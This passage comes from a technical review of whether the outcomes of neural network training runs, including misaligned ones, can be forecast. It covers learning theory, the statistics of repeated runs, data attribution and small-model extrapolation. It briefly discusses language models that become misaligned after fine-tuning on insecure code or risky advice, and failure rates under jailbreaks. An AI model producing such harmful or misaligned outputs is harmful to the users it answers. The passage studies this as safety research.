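The chance that every unit misses a given role is (3/4)^K, and there are four roles to miss. The later terms correct for counting cases with two or three empty roles more than once. The formula gives a success probability of 3/32 for K = 4, about 23% for K = 5, 78% for K = 10 and 98.7% for K = 20. Success becomes practically certain as the network gets wider, because there are more chances to start with a unit in each role.

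Before the computer draws the starting weights, a forecaster can know only these odds about a run. Afterwards, the forecaster can check two signs per unit to see whether the units fill all the roles. In this idealized case, a known-seed forecast takes as little computation as the distribution forecast.

That depends on the noise term vanishing, which doesn't happen in every problem. In another of their examples, the task is to recover a hidden direction from noisy matrices. The direction and its exact opposite are equally good answers, so by symmetry each has probability 1/2. Let s be the strength of the signal, and let m be the overlap between the current guess and the hidden direction, scaled so that its starting value has a variance of 1. Early in training,

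dm = 4(s − 1) m dt + 2√2 dB_t

The drift pulls m back toward zero if s is below 1 and pushes it away if s is above 1, in which case the run heads for one of the two answers. (Ben Arous and colleagues expect such runs to reach the answer quickly but have not proved it.) Solving the equation shows that the accumulated noise has the same effect as adding a random number with variance 1/(s − 1) to the starting value. At s = 2 the start and the noise matter equally, so someone who knows which side of zero a run started on can guess its final side correctly only 75% of the time, even though the distribution over the two answers is still exactly half and half.

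The XOR odds are exact only when the number of dimensions is very large and the points lie very close to their cluster centres. They also describe where runs arrive in the main phase of training, so 29/32 is the chance that a run is stuck at a poor classifier when training appears to have finished. The poor classifiers are not stable, and a run can leave one if the data are noisy and training continues for far longer.

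### When the distribution shrinks to a point

For some properties, theory predicts almost no variation between runs. Benning and Döring (2026), in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension*, prove this for the loss curve under gradient descent and many related methods. As the number of weights N goes to infinity, the loss f_N(X_n) after n steps approaches a fixed number f_n:

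lim P(|f_N(X_n) − f_n| > ε) = 0 for every ε > 0

The starting weights affect f_n only through their overall length. Benning and Döring illustrate this in a 2024 preprint, where they trained a 2.3-million-weight image classifier ten times at each of three optimizer settings. Within each setting, the loss curves nearly coincided.

In principle, one can compute f_n without training, given the optimizer and the statistical properties of the loss function. But the number of operations grows as n⁶, so a thousand steps would take something like 10¹⁸ operations. This makes the formula impractical as a replacement for a real run. The proof is more useful for explaining why loss curves repeat.

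The theorem also makes a strong assumption, that the loss is a random surface that looks statistically the same in every direction around the origin. Benning and Döring explain why they need this with a counterexample in which the loss depends on the weights only through their position along one special direction. The starting point can then matter a great deal, however many other directions there are. The XOR problem has two such special directions, μ and ν, so the assumption excludes the kind of choice that splits the XOR runs.

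*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves the same for the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them. Neither result covers what the trained network does on a particular input. Two runs can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers did.

Another line of theory treats the network as infinitely wide, and it does cover the function the network computes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this limit, which differ in how fast the weights shrink as the network gets wider.

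In the *lazy* version, each weight barely moves during training, though the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. The network's output is then almost a linear function of its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training such a network is a form of linear regression, and with a squared-error loss the result has an explicit formula. An infinitely wide network still starts out as a random function f(x; θ₀), and after training, some of that randomness remains in its outputs for inputs outside the training set. The formula therefore gives a distribution over trained networks, including their behaviour on those inputs.

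In the *rich* version, the final layer's weights are smaller, so the other weights have to move further. The network's output starts at zero everywhere. One can then describe the hidden units as a population, much as a physicist describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The randomness of individual starting weights averages out, so every run should compute the same function, apart from the effects of data order.

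The lazy limit is easier to solve, but the network's internal representations don't change in this limit, so it can't learn new features of the data, and the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. The rich limit allows feature learning but usually has no simple solution.

Real networks are also finite, whereas the prediction that every run succeeds is for infinite width. According to the XOR formula, this prediction is nearly right for 20 hidden units, but with 4 units, 29 in 32 runs fail. Whether a large language model counts as wide depends on how many chances it has to start in a position from which it can learn the skill in question. The split outcomes in small trained transformers suggest that width alone doesn't determine the result when a skill is near the limit of what a model can learn.

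Even at infinite size, the answer can depend on how the limit is taken. Infinitely deep networks again have two natural limits, which scale down each layer's contribution by different amounts. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in the two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't clear which limit is more important to study.

### Does training sample from a Bayesian distribution?

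A different approach is to skip the training process and ask how common each solution is. Suppose someone draws random weights again and again, discards every network that makes a mistake on the training data, and keeps the rest. The surviving networks have a distribution over functions f, which Bayes' rule gives as

P_B(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

Here S is the training set, and the prior P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f before training. P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 if it doesn't. A function has a high prior if many settings of the weights compute it, and such functions tend to be simple. If training draws functions from roughly the posterior P(f | S), one can forecast its outcomes from the prior and the data alone.

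*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from a Bayesian distribution of this kind if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction, stayed the same throughout training, and had the right overall size. Real gradient noise doesn't generally meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to find out whether the distributions agree.

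Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested it by training a network a million times from different starting weights. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell odd from even on 10,000 handwritten digits. They stopped each run as soon as the network made no errors on the training set, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers as one function. They also drew a million samples from P_B, using a standard approximation for wide networks.

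The two distributions were very similar. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability in both. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. For the most common functions, the two probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other network types, other optimizers, and data that included film reviews and pictures of clothing. The lazy wide-network limit did worse on the digits, where ten million samples from it never included functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

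This is good evidence that the prior explains most of what these networks learn, but its precision as a forecast is limited. An error of a factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it would be serious in an estimate of the risk of a dangerous outcome. The batch size and the optimizer also measurably changed the probabilities.

The 913 functions aren't 913 independent tests either. Mingard and colleagues found, as Jordan later did for CIFAR-10, that errors on different images are nearly independent, so the probability of a set of answers is close to the product of the error rates for the individual images. If the two methods agree on which of the 100 images are hard, they will agree on most of the functions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases like the grammar rules, where one choice during training determines hundreds of answers at once.

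### What singular learning theory adds

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies to such choices more directly. It is a theory of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which different weights can compute the same function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare two solutions, a simple one that is misaligned (call it A) and a complex one that does what the developers intended (B). After n training examples, the log-odds between them are approximately

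log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ n(ℓ_B − ℓ_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The ℓ terms are the losses of the two solutions. Each λ is a *learning coefficient*, which measures how complex the solution is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives the simple case where the loss near a solution rises as the sum of d squared variables, so λ = d/2. Any direction in which the weights can change without affecting the loss lowers λ, because more settings of the weights give the same solution.

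Suppose B's loss is 0.01 lower than A's, but its learning coefficient is 20 higher. B's advantage in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while its complexity penalty grows only as log n, so A is more probable on small datasets and B on large ones. The crossover comes at about 19,800 examples, though smaller terms ignored here would move it somewhat. At 19,000 examples the odds favour A by about 1,100 to 1, and at 21,000 they favour B by more than 50,000 to 1. A Bayesian sampler would therefore give mixed outcomes only in a narrow range of dataset sizes, and would almost always give A below that range and B above it.

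If both rules fit the training data equally well, their losses are equal and the odds become n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient gives odds of a million to one for the simpler rule. The remaining terms determine the odds only when the two coefficients are equal. The maze agents' roughly even split between the red and green colour channels seems to be such a case, since nothing makes one channel simpler than the other.

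The main objection is that real training is not a Bayesian sampler. A Bayesian distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so it can't account for path dependence, where the course of training affects what the model ends up doing. In the XOR problem, the good classifiers have a lower loss, so with enough data a Bayesian sampler would almost always return one, even with only four hidden units. But gradient descent reaches a poor one 29 times in 32, because it starts in the wrong basin and doesn't get out in time. Such traps are rare in wide networks, which may partly explain why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement with 1,024 units per layer.

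Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that SGD doesn't necessarily find the solutions that are most probable in the Bayesian sense, but they point to experiments suggesting that the two are at least related. Small transformers trained on a regression task first approached a simple solution that worked in general, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. A Bayesian sampler would make the same move as the number of examples grew. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that no rigorous argument justifies the step from Bayesian learning to SGD. Murfet's group had seen this kind of stage-by-stage learning in language models with about three million parameters, and Murfet did not know whether the same is true of very large ones.

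So the Bayesian account gives a reasonable first guess about which solutions are common. But it could easily be badly wrong about the odds when some runs learn one rule and others learn another from the same data, and a distribution forecast would be most useful in those cases.

### Learning mechanics and its choice of target

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory of deep learning, which they call *learning mechanics*. They want it to describe the training process, the internal representations, the final weights and the performance of a network, starting from the equations of training and making numerical predictions that experiments can test. They hope it will eventually reduce trial and error in setting hyperparameters, help with the design of datasets and give AI safety work a firmer foundation. (They also answer several arguments that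 no such theory is possible.)

Simon and colleagues base learning mechanics on the example of physics, especially statistical mechanics, which predicts the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking its individual molecules. They likewise want learning mechanics mainly to predict coarse aggregate statistics, such as the loss on new data, and to be accurate in the average case. They say explicitly that the theory should not try to describe everything.

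This is a sensible target for properties that vary little between runs. It is riskier when runs split into groups with different outcomes, because the average may not describe any actual run. In the two-cluster example, half the runs become good classifiers and the other half misclassify half the data, so the average accuracy is about 75% and no run is near it. A coarse description can still capture the split. Ben Arous and colleagues reduced a thousand weights to seven numbers and still got both outcomes with the right probabilities, because two of those numbers were the outgoing weights whose signs determined the outcome.

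Choosing those numbers is the main obstacle for language models. In the XOR problem, the mathematicians designed the data, so they knew which directions mattered and what a good solution looked like. Ben Arous and colleagues note that the choice is more open-ended in less structured problems. One would start with a quantity of interest and add others until the equation depends only on quantities already included. No such list is known for a transformer learning from ordinary text. Simon and colleagues say that no one has found a simple description of real data, and that each solvable model of nonlinear networks captures only part of how learning works.

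Fine-tuning may be an easier place to start. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, which would make training nearly linear and much easier to analyse. If so, theory might predict how a given pretrained model responds to a small fine-tuning dataset, but it still wouldn't predict how pretraining runs vary.

We are even further from calculating a distribution over goals. The XOR calculation needed a complete list of possible end states and a measurement that could distinguish them, and we have neither for the goals of a capable agent. Agents also often learn by reinforcement learning, in which their actions affect the data they train on next, while the results above mostly assume that the data come from a fixed source. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open challenge for the theory.

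## Can the distribution be estimated without many full-size runs?

Researchers can't yet derive the odds of each training outcome for a language model from theory, but they could estimate them by training the same setup many times and counting the outcomes. Full-size runs, however, are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Cheaper substitutes exist, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold when different runs learn different rules or goals.

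### What counting would cost

Suppose a fraction p of runs learn some unwanted rule. After n independent runs, the observed fraction has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 10% and n = 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 16%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that none of n runs fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs if none fails, and about 470 if exactly one does. A single run without a failure only shows, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%.

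Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run to date, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of July 2026, that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI has projected that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues.

If each run costs $300 million, 100 runs would cost $30 billion and 300 runs would cost $90 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 300 runs would use up more than two years of spending.

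Developers already pay for many smaller runs, but they can't afford hundreds of copies of the final run. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research.

### Testing one model more thoroughly

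A developer with one model can test it on more questions, but this reduces only the error in measuring that model. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds, separates the sources of error. It trained two architectures on the same 30 seeds and tested the agents repeatedly on a set of maps. In the standard statistical model for such a design, the average score over n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r attempts per map has variance

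σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_map/n_m + σ²_seed×map/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r)

The σ²_seed term comes from real differences between trained agents, and the σ²_map term comes from some maps being harder for every agent. The σ²_seed×map term reflects maps that suit one agent better than another, and the σ²_noise term reflects luck when the same agent tries the same map again. With only one seed (n_s = 1), the σ²_seed term stays at full size no matter how many maps and attempts the developer adds.

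Variance between training runs can make up most of the total. Dufour and colleagues trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored each trained model on ten separate batches of generated images. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. Variance scales with the square of that movement, so about nine-tenths of it came from training.

Ignoring evaluation noise leads researchers to overestimate the spread, because noise in the test makes the runs look more different than they are. Anyone who trains 30 small models to estimate the spread therefore needs to evaluate each one repeatedly, to measure the noise and subtract it.

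### Variance from a single run

In problems with two classes, one run is enough to estimate how much ordinary test accuracy varies between runs. Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* derives a formula for this estimate from a property called *calibration*. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. Training is calibrated if a fraction q of the test images that a fraction q of runs label "cat" really are cats. Earlier researchers found that this is roughly true of neural networks.

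A run gets each real cat in this group wrong with probability 1 − q and each dog wrong with probability q. Cats make up a fraction q of the group, so the average error rate is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Whether a random run gets one particular image wrong is a coin flip with probability q or 1 − q. Its variance is q(1 − q) in both cases, exactly half the group's error rate. This holds for every q, so the variance per image, averaged over the whole test set, is half the overall error rate. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the total score on n images is

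Var(test error) ≈ err/(2n)

A model with a 5% error rate on 10,000 images should thus have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points between runs. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in the spread from task to task. (The check used error rates averaged over many runs, but when accuracy varies this little one run gives nearly the same number.)

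With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, err/(nk), where k is the number of classes. For the full ten-class CIFAR-10 problem, the bound corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.075 points, half the actual value.

The exact formula has another term, (1 − 1/n) times the variance in true error between runs. Jordan drops it because it is close to zero in ordinary training, but calibration doesn't limit its size. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger BERT model 1,000 times from the same checkpoint, the measured error rate had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and the true error had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08. For the smaller BERT, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Across 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the variance in true error was at least six times larger on three test sets of unfamiliar kinds of image than on ordinary test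 sets.

The formula can fail completely when runs learn different rules. Suppose 90% of runs learn the right rule and 10% learn a wrong one, and the test has 10,000 questions on which the two rules disagree. Each run then scores 100% or 0%, and the standard deviation across runs is 30 points. Applied to a single run, with an error rate of 0% or 100%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0 or 0.7 points. Calibration would require the answer that 90% of runs give to be right 90% of the time, but here it is always right. Detecting this takes several runs. The formula is therefore safe for accuracy on familiar data, where the spread is small anyway, but not for the cases that most need a forecast.

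### Many small models

A forecaster could train hundreds of small models, measure how often training succeeds at each size, and extend the trend to the full-size model. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the small-transformer experiments described earlier, argue that a forecast for a larger model needs both the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of successful runs. In their addition experiments, both mostly changed gradually with model size, which makes extrapolation plausible.

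Suppose that 20% of 200 runs succeed at one size and 50% of 200 runs succeed at ten times that size. The log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), have risen by 1.39. If they keep rising by that amount with every tenfold increase in size, 94% of runs will succeed at a thousand times the original size. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of about 84% to 98%, and that interval assumes the log-odds do keep rising at the same rate.

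The trend across model sizes may not be a straight line. In a counting task that Zhao and colleagues also studied, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. And if every small model is below the minimum size for a skill, there are no successes to extrapolate from.

A split can also appear only in larger models, so experiments on smaller ones can miss it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on turning statements into questions with 80 seeds per setting. When 90% of the sentences meant to steer the models favoured the correct English rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70% on the sentences where the two rules disagree. They seemed too small to apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% on the same sentences, and some scored 0%.

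Extrapolation is most believable when the split between outcomes is already visible at several model sizes and the full-size model is not much larger than the largest of them. Neither condition is easy to meet for a frontier model's goals, because small models may be unable to pursue those goals.

### Do data affect small and large models alike?

Small models may still be useful for comparing datasets. Developers regularly try candidate training data on small models and assume that the better dataset will also be better at full size. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets and measured the loss on six test sets.

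The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of the 760-million-parameter models across the ten datasets, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The losses tracked each other even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance, so small models may give an early signal about skills they don't have. With 370 times less compute, the relationship was weak on two of the six test sets, both made up of factual or reading questions.

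Khaddaj and colleagues studied how data affects loss, not how much outcomes vary between seeds. Loss varies so little between runs that one model per dataset can represent the rest. For a property that varies a lot, comparing single models is much less reliable, as the jailbreak experiment showed even for models of the same size. To test whether small models can help forecast the distribution for large ones, an experiment could train many seeds per dataset at each size and check whether a dataset that leads to different outcomes across seeds in small models also does so in large ones.

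### Branching from one pretrained model

Most of the cost of a large model is in pretraining, so another option is to pretrain once and repeat only what comes after. The 1,000 BERT models came from this kind of branching, as did the 80 Qwen2.5 models with a partly re-randomized top. How much of the spread it captures follows from the law of total variance. If c is the pretrained checkpoint and m the measured property,

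Var(m) = E[Var(m | c)] + Var(E[m | c])

E[Var(m | c)] is the average variance among models that share a checkpoint, and Var(E[m | c]) is the variance between checkpoints. Branching from one checkpoint estimates Var(m | c) only for that checkpoint and doesn't measure how much checkpoints differ.

Branching can miss more of the variance than it captures. In the jailbreak experiment, the pretraining run accounted for roughly 32% of the variance in failure rates and the safety-training seed for 19%. For a fixed dataset, branching at the safety-training stage would therefore capture 19 of those 51 percentage points, a little over a third of the variance. It would capture even less of the variation in which prompts a model fails on. In the extreme case, pretraining determines which of two rules a model follows, so a hundred branches from one checkpoint all follow the same rule.

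If a developer already has a pretrained model and is choosing how to fine-tune it, the relevant distribution is over models built on that checkpoint. Branching several fine-tuning runs from the checkpoint samples exactly this distribution, with no need to extrapolate across model sizes. A developer who has not started pretraining needs the full distribution, and branching from an earlier model's checkpoint will probably understate how much outcomes vary.

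A developer could also branch partway through pretraining, which samples more of the randomness but takes more compute per branch. The copying experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that the branches would have to start early, because copies that separated late in training reached much the same solution.

### Predicting the effect of different data

A developer who has already trained several models on one dataset can estimate what the distribution would have been on a slightly different one, without retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this *distributional training data attribution*. Ordinary data attribution estimates how removing a training example would change a single model. They define an example's *distributional influence* as the change in the whole outcome distribution:

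DistInf(z_k) = Δ(m_#μ_D, m_#μ_{D∖z_k})

Here z_k is the example, m_#μ_D is the outcome distribution of the measured property, as before, and D∖z_k is the dataset without the example. Δ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. Let X be the measured value in a run with the example and Y in a run without it. Three choices of Δ are

- mean influence: E(X) − E(Y)
- variance influence: Var(Y) − Var(X)
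- Wasserstein influence: W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the values of X to turn their distribution into that of Y

The choice between mean influence and Wasserstein influence can change which examples look important. If X and Y are normally distributed, X with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and Y with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 3, the mean influence is 0.2 in size but the Wasserstein influence is about 2.0. The toy regression problem described earlier had an example of this kind. A developer who looked only at the mean would conclude that this example hardly matters and might delete it.

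To estimate the new distribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues start with the runs they already have, each of which is one sample from μ_D. For each run they calculate the *response* r, the rate at which the final weights would change as the example's weight in the loss went down, with the starting weights and batches held fixed. The calculation follows the run step by step:

r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t/B) δ_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t)

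I is the identity matrix, B is the batch size, and δ_t is 1 if the example is in the batch at step t and 0 otherwise. When the example is in the batch, the last term adds the effect of reducing its contribution to the weight update at that step. H_t is the curvature of the loss on the batch, and it determines whether earlier effects shrink or grow as training continues. The method doesn't have to store the whole run, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of training.

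If there are N training examples, θ + r/N approximates the weights that the run would have reached without example k. Doing this for every run gives approximate samples from the distribution without that example, and comparing them with the original runs gives the example's influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small concrete-strength dataset by removing a subset of the examples and retraining. The predicted samples were closer to the retrained models than the original models were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, they predicted that removing certain examples would make runs more alike, and retraining confirmed this.

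For large models, an approximation called an *influence function* requires less compute. It uses only the curvature and gradient at the end of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the step-by-step response converges to this approximation when training is long enough, except for movement in directions that don't change the loss. Other researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, but the distributional tests described here all used small networks.

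The method avoids retraining on the changed data, but it still needs enough runs on the original data to show the spread of outcomes, because one original run produces only one approximate sample.

It also assumes the change is small enough for a derivative to describe. Suppose 90% of the original runs follow rule A and 10% follow rule B. Shifting each run's weights slightly will usually leave it following the same rule, so the predicted split stays at 90 to 10. Retraining on the changed data could instead move some runs to the other rule and give, say, 70 to 30. So the method should be better at predicting how outcomes shift within a cluster than how often runs end up in each one. None of the experiments tested it on this kind of split.

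Checking predictions about the effect of removing a single training example also takes many runs. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, and random differences between runs hide the effect. If removal shifts the average by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting the shift reliably takes about 1,600 runs with the example and 1,600 without it. Earlier researchers had concluded that influence functions fail to predict these effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that much of the apparent failure is noise, and that such methods should aim to match the distribution of retrained models rather than any particular one.

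### Predicting misalignment before fine-tuning

A developer might want to predict from a model's internals, before fine-tuning, how badly the fine-tuning will misalign it. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this with two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned the models on risky financial advice or insecure code, then asked them either 320 questions about harmful topics or 1,414 ordinary user questions. Other language models rated the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

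Zhang and colleagues took the model before fine-tuning, recorded its activations (the numbers inside the network) as it read each question, and reduced them to 150 features. They then fitted a linear model that used these features to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning, and tested it on questions left out of the fit. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. For financial advice and ordinary questions, the typical error was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 from guessing the average score every time.

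So the original model already contains some information about where the damage will appear. But the linear model was trained on the fine-tuned model's scores, so it predicts which other questions that same model will answer badly. A predictor that forecasts the damage before fine-tuning would have to be trained on earlier fine-tuning runs, and forecasting a distribution would also require several seeds of each run. Zhang and colleagues note that scores on individual questions depend on the fine-tuning data as well as the original model, which suggests that a predictor fitted on one dataset would do worse on another.

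Their unsuccessful search for a better-aligned solution, described earlier, is also relevant to estimating a spread. They recorded the largest gap in alignment score among pairs of runs in which the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss.

With 24 of the harmful-topic questions, the largest gap was 14.4 points out of 100, which looks like a real alternative solution, but with all 320 it was 1.5. On the ordinary questions, it fell from 9.9 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200. The largest gap among many pairs is usually one where noise favoured the better-aligned run, so it shrinks as more questions reduce the noise. For the same reason, the gap between the best and worst of a few briefly tested runs will exaggerate the true spread.

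In these runs, lower training loss was associated with worse alignment, with a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions. If the same relationship held across seeds, a developer could forecast the loss, which is comparatively easy, and use it to estimate the likely misalignment. Whether it would hold is uncertain, because the evidence comes from one model and one dataset. Some of the correlation may also reflect differences in learning rate, which affect how much a model changes overall.

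### How could anyone check a forecast for a run that happens once?

Suppose one forecaster gives a planned training run a 10% chance of producing a model with some dangerous property, and another gives it a 50% chance. If the model turns out not to have the property, this result favours the 10% forecast by only 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

A surprising result from one run can discredit a very confident forecast, but an expected result does little to confirm one. If one forecaster gave a property a 0.1% chance of appearing and another gave it 10%, its appearance would favour the second forecaster by 100 to 1. Its absence would favour the first by only about 1.1 to 1.

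Weather forecasters see only one outcome for each day, so they check their probabilities against the results of many days. A forecaster of training runs could do the same by recording probabilities for many properties and setups, then checking whether outcomes given a 10% chance occurred about 10% of the time. If the true chance is 10%, it takes about 80 independent results on average to favour a forecaster who says 10% over one who says 20% by 20 to 1. If the true chance is 1%, favouring a forecast of 1% over one of 2% by the same ratio takes nearly 1,000.

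For a property on a continuous scale, such as a test score, forecasters can record the percentile of the forecast distribution where each result falls. Good forecasts produce percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. If too many fall near 0 or 100, the forecast distributions were too narrow.

A forecast can pass these checks without being useful. Someone who gives every run a 10% chance of failure, because 10% of past runs failed, will be right on average but can't tell a risky setup from a safe one. To catch this, we can use a scoring rule, such as the squared error between the probability and the outcome (1 if the property appears, 0 if not), and require the forecaster to score better than the constant guess.

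The results also have to be reasonably independent. If a model has learned the wrong grammar rule, a thousand of its answers count as one result, so measuring many properties of one model can't replace testing many setups. Jordan's 511 tasks are a good example of testing a forecast across setups, although they overlap a good deal because they all come from the same collection of images.

Forecasters also need to fix the details in advance, or they can choose a definition of "dangerous" that suits the result. *Memory or a Clock?*, for example, used a plan file to fix the architectures, the task, the training budget and a rule for generating the seeds before any run started, so nobody could pick favourable seeds later. A plan for a forecast would also include the probabilities and the test that decides each outcome.

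Researchers can check a forecast more directly in small setups, where they can train 200 models and compare the forecast with the actual distribution. A method that passes at several sizes deserves more trust at the next size up. But the six-layer grammar models split in a way that the three-layer ones didn't, and a method with an excellent record on small models could miss such a split. If the new cluster contained 10% of full-size runs, the first full-size run would probably land outside it, and the forecast would appear correct.

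## Can the outcome of one particular run be predicted before it ends?

A distribution forecast gives every run of a setup the same odds. To improve on those odds for one run, a forecaster needs information about that run, such as its starting weights or how its first few thousand steps went. How much this helps depends on when during training the property becomes fixed. The most accurate predictions so far come from an easier version of the problem, in which someone has already done a nearly identical run.

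### Predicting a run from an earlier copy

Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to predict how one model would have turned out if its training data had been slightly different. They call this *single-model data attribution*, as distinct from distributional attribution, which estimates how the distribution of outcomes across training runs would change. They fix the starting weights, the data order and all other randomness, so the result depends only on the data.

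Give each training example a weight w_i, where 1 means that the run uses the example normally and 0 means that it leaves the example out. Let f(w) be the measured property of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question. MAGIC approximates f by a straight line around the full dataset:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ_i (w_i − 1) ∂f/∂w_i

Here f(1) is the result of the original run, and ∂f/∂w_i is the rate at which the result changes with the weight of example i. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one set of these derivatives gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data.

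The derivatives are hard to compute because changing one example alters a training step, which alters every later step. MAGIC therefore works backward through the finished run. It first calculates how f depends on the final weights. Then, for each earlier step, it reloads the weights and the batch and uses the chain rule to find how much each example in the batch affected f through that step, and how f depends on the weights just before it. Adding up the contributions from all the steps gives the exact derivatives. In practice, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each new test question.

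To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model many times with the same random draws, each time dropping a different random 1% of the training data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. Those methods are designed to predict the average over seeds, which may explain part of the gap. Accuracy fell as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because the straight line is a good approximation only near the full dataset.

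So differences that look like pure chance across seeds can be almost fully predictable within one seed. MAGIC can predict how a second run on slightly different data would end, but it needs the complete record of the first run, so it can't predict the first run's outcome before that run ends.

The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect, but many standard training recipes don't behave this way. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could restore smoothness by training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the predictions then can't account for data the model saw in those steps. A follow-up, *MathaMAGICal* (2026), also found that whether such predictions are valid depends on the training recipe. Over a full run, the quantity that MAGIC carries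 backward grew too large for the computer to store.

### Forecasts from the starting weights

In the idealized XOR network, checking two signs per hidden unit was enough to predict how a run would end. Researchers have looked for similar predictors in networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p.

Networks often solve this task by arranging the numbers around circles. A circle of frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/p, so adding numbers becomes adding angles. Many frequencies would work, and the random starting weights contain a little of each. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied which frequencies survive training. With p = 59 there are 29 possible frequencies, and usually only three to five remain at the end.

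Ding and colleagues took ten random starting versions of the embedding, the part of the network that turns each number into a list of values. They trained from each one 50 times, changing the network's other starting weights and the choice of training examples. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they changed the strengths by hand, a frequency made much stronger than the rest survived nearly every time, and one made much weaker rarely did. This is good evidence that initial strength helps cause survival.

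Predicting the survivors of a particular run is harder. A simple classifier predicted whether each frequency would survive from its initial strength and its rate of change at step 4 of 30,000, and was right 83.8% of the time. But always guessing "dead" would be right 83% to 90% of the time if 24 to 26 of the 29 frequencies die, so this accuracy is not evidence of much skill. The early signs are more useful for estimating a frequency's odds of survival than for identifying the survivors. Frequencies with almost no initial strength also sometimes recovered. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the starting embedding, and the trained network still ended up with four.

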